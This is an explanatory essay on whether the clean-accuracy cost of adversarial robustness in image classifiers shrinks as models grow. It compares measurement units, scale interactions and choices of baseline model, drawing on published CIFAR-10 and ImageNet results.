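# Measuring whether the accuracy cost of adversarial robustness shrinks as models grow

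## What is the robustness cost, and what would it mean for it to shrink?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when somebody has deliberately altered its inputs to make it fail. Researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into fixed categories. A classifier trained to resist such alterations usually makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures than one trained without a defence. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that ordinary accuracy fell further as they trained against stronger alterations, and they argued that some of the loss may be unavoidable. But they also found that robust training could improve ordinary accuracy when there were very few training pictures, though the benefit faded and then reversed as the training set grew.

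Published studies disagree about whether this loss shrinks as models grow, partly because they measure different things under similar names.

### Adversarial inputs and the perturbation budget

In a well-known example of an adversarial input, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda and changed how GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled it (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014). The classifier labelled the altered panda a gibbon, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017). The pattern changed each pixel value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and a person sees no difference between the two photographs.

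The pattern looks like noise, but Goodfellow and colleagues calculated it from the network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For each pixel value, they computed whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. They then moved every value by the same tiny amount in the direction that did. If a unit in the network sums *n* inputs with weights of average size *m*, shifting each input by ε in the worst direction moves the sum by ε*mn*, which can be large when *n* is in the many thousands. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out in the sum.

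The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an attacker may make. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, so no pixel value may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, it is usually 4/255. Some studies limit the overall (Euclidean) size of the change instead of the change to each value. In every case, the budget is meant to be too small to alter what the picture shows. A robustness figure means little unless the budget is stated with it.

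### Training against attacks and testing with them

The most common defence is adversarial training, which means training the model on inputs that an attack has already altered. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

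Here *x* is a picture, *y* its correct label, θ the model's parameters, *L* the loss and δ the alteration. In the inner maximum, the attacker finds the alteration within the budget that raises the loss most. In the outer minimum, the trainer chooses the parameters that minimize the average loss over the data after these alterations.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD moves the picture in several small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss. If a step takes the picture outside the budget, PGD moves it back to the nearest allowed point.

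Testing has the same difficulty. A picture should count towards robust accuracy only if no allowed alteration makes the model misclassify it, but in practice researchers run an attack and count the pictures on which it fails. A weak attack therefore makes a model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two causes of failure in PGD, its fixed step size and the usual loss function. When a model is almost certain of the right answer, the gradient of this loss can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving the attack no direction to follow.

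Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, combines two improved versions of PGD with two other kinds of attack, one of which needs no access to the model's gradients. It requires no tuning. They tried it on more than 50 published classifiers, and in all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. For 13 models the reduction was more than 10%. AutoAttack has since become the usual test, and the public leaderboard introduced in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is based on it. PGD figures are still common because PGD takes less compute. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that for recent models they are usually about a point higher than AutoAttack figures.

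### The trade-off weight

The formula above has no explicit setting for how much ordinary accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, supplied one with a method called TRADES. In the notation of Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, lightly adapted, it minimises

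$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is the set of probabilities that the model assigns to the classes. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. It penalises the model for changing its answer under attack, whether or not that answer was right. The trade-off weight β sets how much this stability counts against ordinary accuracy.

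Zhang and colleagues trained the same network, a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with ten values of the weight. Three of them show the pattern, with robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images classified correctly, by 4.3 points and raised robust accuracy by about 18. Raising β from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raised robust accuracy by only 6. On MNIST, a much easier dataset of handwritten digits, varying β over the same range changed clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

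So a network of a given size has a range of possible robustness costs, and the person training it picks one by setting β. Common choices on CIFAR-10 are 6, which *SORA* (2026) adopts on the recommendation of Zhang and colleagues, and 5, which Bartoldson and colleagues used. If a small network were trained at β = 5 and a large one at β = 1, the large one could show a cost about five points lower even if size had no effect.

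### Two quantities called a gap

Measuring the cost takes three numbers:

- *S*, the clean accuracy of a standard model, one trained on ordinary data with no defence;
- *C*, the clean accuracy of the robust model;
- *R*, the robust accuracy of that same robust model, under a stated attack and budget.

Papers on robustness nearly always report *C* and *R*, but *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of 186 robust models with standard ones, points out that they rarely report *S*. Without *S*, a reader who sees that a robust model has 84% clean accuracy cannot tell whether robustness lowered it by two points or ten.

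"Robustness gap" can mean either of two differences between these numbers. The clean-accuracy cost, *S* − *C*, is the accuracy on ordinary inputs that the model's owner gives up in exchange for protection. The attack drop, *C* − *R*, is the accuracy that an attacker can still take away from the protected model. Zhang and colleagues call the attack drop the boundary error because it is the share of pictures that the model gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, close enough for an attacker to push them across.

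The robust model's clean accuracy, *C*, appears in both differences with opposite signs. Suppose a standard model has 95% clean accuracy and a robust model has 85% clean and 50% robust accuracy. The cost is 10 points and the attack drop is 35. If a larger robust model reaches 90% clean accuracy and the other two numbers stay the same, the cost falls to 5 points and the attack drop rises to 40. Anyone who calls the attack drop "the gap" will report that it widened, even though none of the three accuracies fell.

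This happens in real results. Mądry and colleagues trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 and a second version with layers ten times as wide. They trained each with and without adversarial training, at a budget of 8/255. The last three rows below follow from their figures by subtraction.

| | Original network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, clean accuracy (*S*) | 92.7% | 95.2% |
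| Robust model, clean accuracy (*C*) | 79.4% | 87.3% |
| Robust model, accuracy under PGD (*R*) | 43.7% | 45.8% |
| Clean-accuracy cost (*S* − *C*) | 13.3 points | 7.9 points |
| Attack drop (*C* − *R*) | 35.7 points | 41.5 points |
| Sum of the two (*S* − *R*) | 49.0 points | 49.4 points |

Across the same four networks, the cost fell by 5.4 points, the attack drop rose by 5.8, and their sum barely changed. Some writers also use the sum. The "gap" that Bartoldson and colleagues set out to explain on CIFAR-10 is the difference between the best clean accuracy of any model, about 100%, and the best robust accuracy, a little over 70%. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) uses "robust gap" differently, for the difference between robust accuracy on the training images and on the test images, which measures overfitting and has no bearing on the cost.

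*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) helps explain why the cost and the attack drop can move in different directions. A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly and its prediction stays the same under every allowed alteration. In the paper's TRADES experiments on CIFAR-10, wider networks trained at the same β classified more pictures correctly, but their predictions stayed the same under alteration for fewer pictures.

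A small attack drop is also not good in itself, because an inaccurate model can have one. A classifier that labels every image "cat" has an attack drop of zero, since no alteration changes its answer, but it is right on only one in ten CIFAR-10 images. Mądry and colleagues found that some very small networks trained against PGD gave the same class for every input, although ordinary training could have made them accurate. To judge whether the robustness cost shrinks, we therefore need to look at the clean-accuracy cost together with the robust accuracy the model achieves.

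### What "larger" can mean

The simplest measure of scale is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Many robustness studies use WideResNets, a family of image classifiers named by their depth and width. WideResNet-28-10 has about 36 million parameters and WideResNet-70-16 has about 266 million. Widening or deepening a network adds parameters, but the two changes may affect robustness differently.

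Scale can also mean the amount of training data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so recent work adds synthetic ones made by image generators. To study scaling, Bartoldson and colleagues trained models on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images.

The third measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) spent on training. It depends on model size and the amount of data. In adversarial training it also depends on the attack, because each PGD step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that with a ten-step attack, each training iteration takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. A standard model and a robust model of the same size, trained on the same number of images, can therefore differ greatly in training compute.

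Parameter count and training compute can rank the same models differently by size. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WideResNet with 79 million parameters, using more data but the same training compute as an earlier record-holding WideResNet with 267 million parameters. The smaller network reached 71.59% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, against 70.69% for the larger. The better model was therefore less than a third of the size by parameter count but equal in training compute.

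### Three claims about shrinking

"The cost shrinks with scale" can be shorthand for any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the cost is smaller in larger models within the range of sizes tested. Results from two sizes are enough to support it for that pair, as those from Mądry and colleagues' networks do.

A stronger claim is that the cost keeps falling as models grow. Testing it requires models of several sizes, preferably spread over a wide range. If four models of increasing size had costs of 12, 8, 7 and 7 points, the largest would have a lower cost than the smallest, but the cost would have stopped falling.

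The strongest claim is that the cost reaches zero, so that a large enough robust model is as accurate on ordinary inputs as a standard one. A cost can fall for ever without getting there. Suppose it starts at 12 points and every tenfold increase in size halves its distance from 4 points. The sequence runs 12, 8, 6, 5, 4.5, always downward and never below 4. In symbols, with *N* for size,

$$\text{cost}(N)=c_\infty+a\,N^{-\alpha}$$

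with *a* and α positive. The cost falls at every size whatever the floor $c_\infty$ is, and it approaches zero only if the floor is zero. The first few models in a series may say very little about the floor. Small costs are also hard to measure: on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures, the standard error of an accuracy near 90% is about 0.3 points, so a true cost of a few tenths of a point is difficult to tell from none.

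### What a measurement has to settle

Anyone who wants to test one of these claims has to make several choices first:

- **Unit.** The cost can be a number of percentage points, a share of the standard model's accuracy, or a comparison of error rates.
- **Reference model.** The standard model can have the same architecture as the robust one, the same training compute, or simply the best accuracy available.
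- **Kind of scale.** Parameters, data and compute can grow together, or one can grow while the others stay fixed.
- **Attack and budget.** These determine what the robust model has to withstand and how strictly the test checks it.
- **Operating point.** Models of different sizes can share the same β or the same robust accuracy, or the comparison can cover the whole range of trade-offs open to each.
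- **Range.** The sizes tested can support a statement about those sizes alone, or serve as the basis for a forecast about larger ones.

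## Should the cost be counted in points, as a share of accuracy, or in errors?

Subtracting a robust model's clean accuracy, *C*, from a standard model's, *S*, is one way to measure the accuracy cost of robustness. The choice of unit affects how large the cost sounds for a single pair of models, and it can also determine whether the cost shrinks or grows as models get larger.

Four measures are enough to show the problem. In the formulas, accuracies are fractions, so 80% is 0.8.

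| Measure | Formula | Value when robustness costs nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-accuracy cost | $S-C$ | 0 |
| Relative cost | $(S-C)/S$ | 0 |
| Error ratio | $(1-C)/(1-S)$ | 1 |
| Log-odds gap | $\ln\frac{S}{1-S}-\ln\frac{C}{1-C}$ | 0 |

The clean-accuracy cost is the accuracy lost in percentage points, and the relative cost is the same loss as a share of the standard model's accuracy. An error ratio of 2 means that the robust model makes twice as many mistakes as the standard model. The log-odds gap is the difference between the two models' log-odds. The odds are the number of right answers for every wrong one, so 80% accuracy gives odds of 4, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, and they are 0 at 50% accuracy, 1.4 at 80%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. Going from 90% to 99% is therefore a larger change in log-odds than going from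 50% to 80%.

### One series of models, three trends

Take three invented pairs of models, each pair larger than the last:

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, clean accuracy (*S*) | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| Robust model, clean accuracy (*C*) | 30% | 68% | 85% |
| Clean-accuracy cost | 10 points | 12 points | 10 points |
| Relative cost | 25% | 15% | 10.5% |
| Error ratio | 1.17 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
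| Log-odds gap | 0.44 | 0.63 | 1.21 |

The cost has no trend when measured in points. It falls by more than half as a share of accuracy, but grows at every step when measured by the error ratio or the log-odds gap. Three researchers with the same six accuracies could therefore report, without any arithmetic error, that the cost stays flat, shrinks or grows.

Which row matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Suppose each model classifies 1,000 pictures. The small standard model gets 600 wrong and its robust counterpart 700. The medium pair get 200 and 320 wrong, and the large pair 50 and 150. Someone who pays a fixed price for each mistake, such as a sorting office that sends a person to retrieve each misrouted parcel, cares about the number of extra mistakes. The robust models make 100, 120 and 100 more mistakes than the standard ones, so the cost in points is 10, 12 and 10.

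Someone who values a system for what it gets right may prefer the relative cost. The small robust model loses 100 of the standard model's 400 correct answers, or a quarter, while the large one loses 100 of 950, or about a tenth. (These are net figures, since a robust model can also get some pictures right that the standard model gets wrong.) The error ratio suits a user who has already built around the standard model's failure rate. A review team sized for the large standard model's 50 failures per thousand would have to triple to handle the robust model's 150, while a team sized for the small standard model's 600 would have to grow by only a sixth to handle 700.

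Everyday users don't ask for a log-odds gap, but it has the advantage of treating right and wrong answers alike, since counting errors instead of correct answers changes only its sign. Ratios lack this property. The large robust model has 10.5% fewer correct answers than the standard one but 200% more errors, though both figures describe the same ten-point drop in accuracy. The same problem arises in health research, where *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* explains that the size of a relative inequality depends on whether one counts people with a disease or people without it. Anyone who compares language models by attack success rate, the share of attacks that work, has likewise chosen to count failures.

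The log-odds gap also combines the two ratios:

$$\ln\frac{S}{1-S}-\ln\frac{C}{1-C}=\ln\frac{S}{C}+\ln\frac{1-C}{1-S}$$

The log-odds gap is the logarithm of the accuracy ratio plus the logarithm of the error ratio. These two terms are 0.29 and 0.15 for the small pair, and 0.11 and 1.10 for the large pair. So when models are accurate, most of the gap comes from the error ratio.

### Why a constant gap looks like a trend

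Suppose that robust training costs every model the same number of points, *d*, and that larger standard models are more accurate. Substituting $C=S-d$ gives

$$\text{relative cost}=\frac{d}{S},\qquad \text{error ratio}=\frac{1-S+d}{1-S}=1+\frac{d}{1-S}$$

If *d* stays constant as *S* rises, the relative cost, *d*/*S*, must fall and the error ratio, 1 + *d*/(1 − *S*), must rise, whatever is happening inside the networks. With a cost of 5 points, standard accuracies of 50%, 90% and 99% give relative costs of 10%, 5.6% and 5.1%, and error ratios of 1.1, 1.5 and 6. The log-odds gap falls while *S* and *C* add up to less than 100% and rises once they add up to more. Most published image classifiers are well past that point, so their log-odds gap rises.

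When larger models lose exactly as many points as smaller ones, a study that reports the cost only as a share of accuracy can find that it shrinks, and a study that reports only error ratios can find that it grows.

The same algebra shows when the measures agree. Let the cost in points go from $d_1$ to $d_2$ as the standard model's accuracy rises from $S_1$ to $S_2$. Then

- the relative cost falls if $d_2/d_1 < S_2/S_1$, a threshold above 1;
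- the cost in points falls if $d_2/d_1 < 1$;
- the error ratio falls if $d_2/d_1 < (1-S_2)/(1-S_1)$, a threshold below 1.

When the larger standard model is more accurate, the error ratio is the hardest of these measures to reduce. If it falls, the cost in points and the relative cost also fall, and so does the log-odds gap, because both of its parts shrink. If the relative cost rises, the other three measures rise too. These are the only two cases in which all four move the same way. The measures also agree when the two standard models are equally accurate, because only *C* can differ.

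The range of disagreement can be wide. In the invented series, the medium pair has a cost of 12 points. For the large pair, with its standard model at 95%, each measure sets a different limit below which the cost counts as smaller:

| Measure | The large pair's cost is smaller if it is below |
|---|---|
| Error ratio | 3.0 points |
| Log-odds gap | 4.0 points |
| Clean-accuracy cost | 12.0 points |
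| Relative cost | 14.25 points |

If the cost is between 3 and 14.25 points, two careful people could disagree about the trend depending on how they count the cost. They could also disagree about yearly averages over many published models if standard accuracy has risen over those years.

Widening the residual networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 reduced all four measures. The cost fell from 13.3 points to 7.9, the relative cost from 14.3% to 8.3%, the error ratio from 2.82 to 2.65 and the log-odds gap from 1.19 to 1.06. If the four test results, each from 10,000 pictures, are treated as independent, the standard error of the change in the error ratio is about 0.18, as large as the change. The fall in points is more than eight times its standard error. The results are therefore strong evidence that the wider network lost fewer points, but weak evidence that robustness multiplied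 its errors by a smaller factor.

### Ceilings and floors

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and this alone can make a cost in points shrink. The cost can never be larger than the robust model's error rate, so a robust model with 97% clean accuracy has a cost of at most 3 points. If robust training doubles the error rate at every model size, and standard models from smallest to largest have error rates of 20%, 10%, 5% and 1%, then the costs are 20, 10, 5 and 1 points. The cost in points shrinks even though the largest robust model still makes twice as many mistakes as its standard counterpart. On an easy dataset the ceiling can hide the cost almost completely, which may partly explain why changing β had so little effect on clean accuracy on MNIST.

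The lower end of the accuracy scale is the accuracy of guessing, which is 10% with ten equally common classes. A standard model with 15% accuracy therefore has only 5 points to lose before its robust counterpart is no better than guessing. If a series starts with models this weak, the cost in points can grow simply because larger models have more to lose. One remedy is to subtract the guessing rate from *S* before computing the relative cost. In the invented series, with ten classes, this raises the small pair's relative cost from 25% to 33% and the large pair's from 10.5% to 11.8%. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, the guessing rate is about 0.1%, so the correction hardly matters.

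The error ratio becomes less reliable near 100% accuracy because it divides by a very small number. A standard model with 99.5% accuracy makes 50 mistakes on CIFAR-10's test set, and chance variation gives that count a standard error of about 7, or 14%. Wrong labels in the test set also distort the ratio. Suppose 2 points of each model's error in the large pair came from mislabelled pictures that both models had classified correctly. Removing those errors would raise the ratio from 3.0 (15/5) to 4.3 (13/3) but leave the cost at 10 points.

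### How robustness researchers have tried to allow for accuracy

The choice of unit raises the same questions in other kinds of robustness research. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of damage, such as noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, to ImageNet pictures at five levels of severity. No attacker chooses the damage. The benchmark compares one model's results on damaged and undamaged pictures, so the difference resembles the attack drop more than the clean-accuracy cost.

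They scored each model in two ways, both relative to AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. For a corruption *c*, with $E_{s,c}$ for the error rate at severity *s*, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_s E_{s,c}}{\sum_s E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

and the relative corruption error first subtracts each model's error on undamaged pictures:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c=\frac{\sum_s (E_{s,c}-E_{\text{clean}})}{\sum_s (E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}})}$$

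The mean corruption error (mCE) and the relative mCE are averages over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100 on both by construction, and lower scores are better.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

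From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell by almost a quarter while the relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better accuracy explained most of the improvement and that corruption robustness itself had barely changed.

That conclusion also depends on whether the loss is counted in points or as a share of accuracy. Despite its name, the relative corruption error compares the points that models lose, not the shares. Under Gaussian noise, AlexNet's error rate rises by 45 points, from 43.5% to 88.6%. ResNet-50's rises by about 47, from 23.9% to roughly 71%, so its relative corruption error is slightly worse. But AlexNet has lost 80% of its correct answers and ResNet-50 only 62%. Counting points makes AlexNet look steady because it gets just 11% of the noisy pictures right and could not have lost many more points.

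The results for larger models are easier to interpret because both scores improved together. Moving from ResNeXt-50 to the larger ResNeXt-101 lowered the mCE from 68.2 to 62.2 and the relative mCE from 88.6 to 80.1. Both scores also improved with a larger model from DenseNet, another family of image classifiers. The field still uses both scores, and *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) describes them as the basic metrics.

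A year later, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, replaced the single baseline with a trend line. They tested 204 ImageNet models on new sets of photographs and found that a standard model's accuracy on the original test set predicted its accuracy on the new ones very closely. They call the part that this does not predict effective robustness:

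$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the original test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new one, and β is the function that gives the accuracy predicted by the trend line (unrelated to the trade-off weight). Their example shows why they wanted this measure. One model falls from 80% to 75%, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the new test set, but mainly because it started higher.

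Taori and colleagues fitted the line on log-odds axes, where it described the standard models well. On ImageNetV2, a repeat of the original ImageNet test set with new pictures, the fit was nearly perfect. A good fit is an empirical reason for choosing a scale, and researchers could apply the same test to the cost of robustness by plotting *C* against *S* for models of many sizes. If the points lay on a line parallel to the diagonal on log-odds axes, the log-odds gap would be constant, and any change in the cost in points would be the change expected from rising accuracy alone.

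Such a baseline can still mislead. Other researchers had built one of the test sets, ImageNet-A, only from pictures that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Because of this selection, models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while scores rose steeply among more accurate models, so Taori and colleagues had to fit a line with a bend.

Effective robustness also leaves out any accuracy lost to the defence. On two sets of unmodified video frames, where each model's score depends on its worst prediction among neighbouring frames, adversarially trained models scored an average of 6.7 and 4.9 points above the trend line for models of their accuracy. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on the same two tests than a ResNet-50 without the defence. Taori and colleagues therefore also ask for relative robustness, which is the defended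 model's accuracy on the new pictures minus that of the undefended model it came from. They think a useful defence should score above zero on both measures.

Research on label noise, meaning wrong labels in the training data, contains a direct argument about the relative cost. Sáez, Luengo and Herrera (2015), in *Evaluating the classifier behavior with noisy data considering performance and robustness*, examined a measure called the relative loss of accuracy, $(A_0-A_x)/A_0$. It has the same form as the relative cost, with $A_0$ for the accuracy after training on the original labels and $A_x$ for the accuracy after somebody corrupts *x*% of them. Their main objection is that it rewards bad classifiers. One that guesses between two equally common classes is right half the time with or without the noise, so it has a loss of zero and counts as perfectly robust. They proposed the equalized loss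 of accuracy instead:

$$\mathrm{ELA}=\frac{100-A_x}{A_0}=\frac{A_0-A_x}{A_0}+\frac{100-A_0}{A_0}$$

The added term penalises a classifier for being inaccurate to begin with. Sáez and colleagues compared a decision tree with a support vector machine on 32 datasets, after corrupting 10% of the training labels. The decision tree did better on 23 datasets and the support vector machine on 9 when measured by relative loss, but each did better on 16 when measured by equalized loss.

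In their results, the classifier with the better equalized loss on each of the 32 datasets was also the one with the higher accuracy after the labels were corrupted, so the new measure picked the same winners as plain accuracy. It would be a poor guide to whether the robustness cost shrinks, because the corresponding formula, (1 − *C*)/*S*, falls as models improve even if robustness doesn't reduce accuracy. For standard accuracies of 40%, 80% and 95% with *C* equal to *S*, it goes from 1.5 to 0.25 to 0.05. *How Noisy Data Affects Geometric Semantic Genetic Programming* (Miranda, Oliveira and colleagues, 2017) later adapted both this measure and the older one to models that predict a number instead of a class.

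### Trends that disappear on another scale

Statisticians call a cost that changes with model size an interaction, because the effect of one factor (robust training) depends on the level of another (model size). Psychologists have discussed for decades what an interaction can prove. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory experiment in which people recall items after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions, and the probability of recall falls further in one condition than in the other. This does not by itself show that people forget faster in that condition, because probability of recall is only an indirect sign of how much information they have kept. Loftus drew four possible curves linking the two. The difference in forgetting remained with two of the curves, vanished with the third, and reversed with the fourth.

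*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with a driving example. On a 100 km journey, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while the same 10 km/h increase from 60 to 70 saves about 14.

Loftus showed that an order-preserving change of scale can remove or reverse any interaction except a crossover, in which A beats B in one setting and loses to it in another. The usual robustness result has no crossover, since the standard model is more accurate than the robust one at both sizes and the larger model is more accurate under both kinds of training. So some scale must exist on which the cost does not shrink, even for the networks of Mądry and colleagues, where all four measures fell. One such scale is the average number of pictures per mistake. The original standard network makes a mistake every 13.7 pictures and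 the robust one every 4.9, a gap of 8.8. For the wider networks the figures are 20.8 and 7.9, and the gap grows to 13.0.

Two kinds of finding do not depend on the unit. One is a true crossover, such as the result from Tsipras and colleagues that robust training improved ordinary accuracy with very few training images and reduced it with many. No change of scale can remove that reversal. The other is a cost of exactly zero, because two equal accuracies are equal in any unit. A claim that the cost *reaches* zero is therefore independent of the unit, but a claim that it *approaches* zero is not. However, Wagenmakers and colleagues call a pattern in which two conditions tie "borderline nonremovable", because the tie itself needs statistical support and small differences are hardest to detect when performance is near its ceiling.

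Loftus's argument was still not common knowledge among psychologists 33 years later. Wagenmakers and colleagues found it in none of 14 introductory statistics textbooks. They showed made-up results to 100 students and academics, and only four recognised the interaction that a change of scale could remove. Of 66 significant interactions in one year of the journal *Psychology and Aging*, they classified four as ones that no change of scale could remove. More recently, *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* repeated the warning for yes-or-no outcomes and for scales with floors and ceilings, both of which apply to accuracy.

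Critics have objected that researchers should simply choose the right scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues answer that there may be no single right scale, because a psychological process depends on neural processes that have their own scales. In the debate over forgetting, Slamecka argued that researchers can study forgetting without any theory of the underlying process. Bogartz replied that the word "forgetting" already refers to such a process.

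This disagreement helps separate two claims about robustness. Wagenmakers and colleagues don't object to describing observed results, such as "the larger robust model makes fewer extra mistakes per thousand pictures." But "robustness and accuracy conflict less in larger networks" is a claim about an underlying relationship, and a smaller accuracy loss in points is not enough to support it. For such claims, they suggest checking whether the pattern holds on several plausible scales, including log-odds, and matching the groups at the start. For robustness, matching would mean comparing small and large standard models of equal accuracy, where the four measures must agree.

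### Differences and ratios in public health

Researchers who monitor health inequality face nearly the same choice between points and the error ratio, with death rates in place of error rates. *Measuring health disparities* compares Black and White infant mortality from 1999 to 2010. Over the whole period, the Black rate fell by 19% and the White rate by 10.2%, so the gap narrowed both as a difference and as a ratio. But between 2008 and 2009, both rates fell and the difference between them narrowed, while the ratio grew. This happens when the difference shrinks by a smaller proportion than the lower of the two rates, and the same condition makes an accuracy cost fall in points while the error ratio rises.

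Some have concluded that ratios are misleading in principle. Scanlan argued that a rising ratio is nearly inevitable as mortality declines. *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*, which compared maternal and child health across countries, found that ratios and differences both depend on the overall level of mortality. Small ratios are almost inevitable where death rates are high, and small differences where rates are very low or very high. But it also found that some countries had kept ratios low as mortality fell, so ratios don't always rise. It recommends using either measure only together with the overall level. *Variations in relative health inequalities* later supported this advice, particularly for populations with high rates of illness or death.

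*Long-term trends of inequalities in mortality in 6 European countries* reports that researchers and policy-makers do not agree on whether to measure health inequality by differences or ratios. It leans towards differences, because extra deaths affect people's lives and a large ratio between two rare events does not. Asada (2010), in *On the Choice of Absolute or Relative Inequality Measures*, summarises advice from Harper and colleagues to use ratios when the analyst cares only about inequality, and differences when the analyst also cares about the general level of health. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Health Inequality Measurements* warns that an author can easily present whichever measure best supports a chosen conclusion. Even so, Harper, King and Young (2013), in *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*, note that empirical studies do not often present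 both.

The argument for using differences applies well to a classifier whose owner pays for each mistake. It is weaker when the standard model's failure rate is already the highest that users will accept, because tripling even rare failures may make the robust model unacceptable. Researchers can leave the choice of measure to readers by publishing *S* and *C* for every model size, along with the number of test pictures. Anyone can then calculate all four measures and see whether the trend depends on which one is used.

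## Which standard model should the robust one be compared with?

Every measure of the accuracy cost uses the clean accuracy of a standard model, *S*, and the choice of that model can double the result. In July 2026, Bunzel compared the same set of robust models with several standard ones. On ImageNet, the average accuracy cost was 17.9 points against the most accurate standard model on record, 9.5 against the median one, and 8.5 against a standard model with the same architecture as the robust one.

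### The VanillaBench comparison

Bunzel took the 186 models in VanillaBench from the RobustBench leaderboard. RobustBench is a good source of clean and robust accuracies because, as Croce and colleagues explain, its organisers run the tests themselves instead of relying on self-reported figures. They also exclude classifiers that standard attacks cannot test properly, such as those that make random choices. Each entry lists the network's architecture and any extra training data.

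RobustBench is less suited to questions about size. It collects models that researchers published, usually to set a record or demonstrate a method, rather than a planned series of small and large networks trained the same way. It also contains almost no standard models, so Bunzel had to find *S* elsewhere.

Most of the references come from Papers with Code, a website that gathers published results. For each dataset, Bunzel computed the best accuracy listed there, the median, and the median of the top ten. A fourth reference is the best accuracy published up to the year of the robust model. The fifth is a standard model of the same architecture, with an accuracy taken from a code library or from the paper that introduced the network. These are the average costs in points:

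| Test and budget | Robust models | Best | Median | Top-ten median | Best up to that year | Same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 27.2 | 29.4 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 16.7 | 17.8 | 8.5 |

(CIFAR-100 has small pictures like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.)

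In every row, the accuracy gap is smallest when the robust model is compared with a standard model of the same architecture. On ImageNet, this gap makes up 8.5 of the 17.9 points between the robust model and the best standard model. The other 9.4 points separate the best standard model from standard models of the architectures that robustness researchers use, so robust training doesn't cause them.

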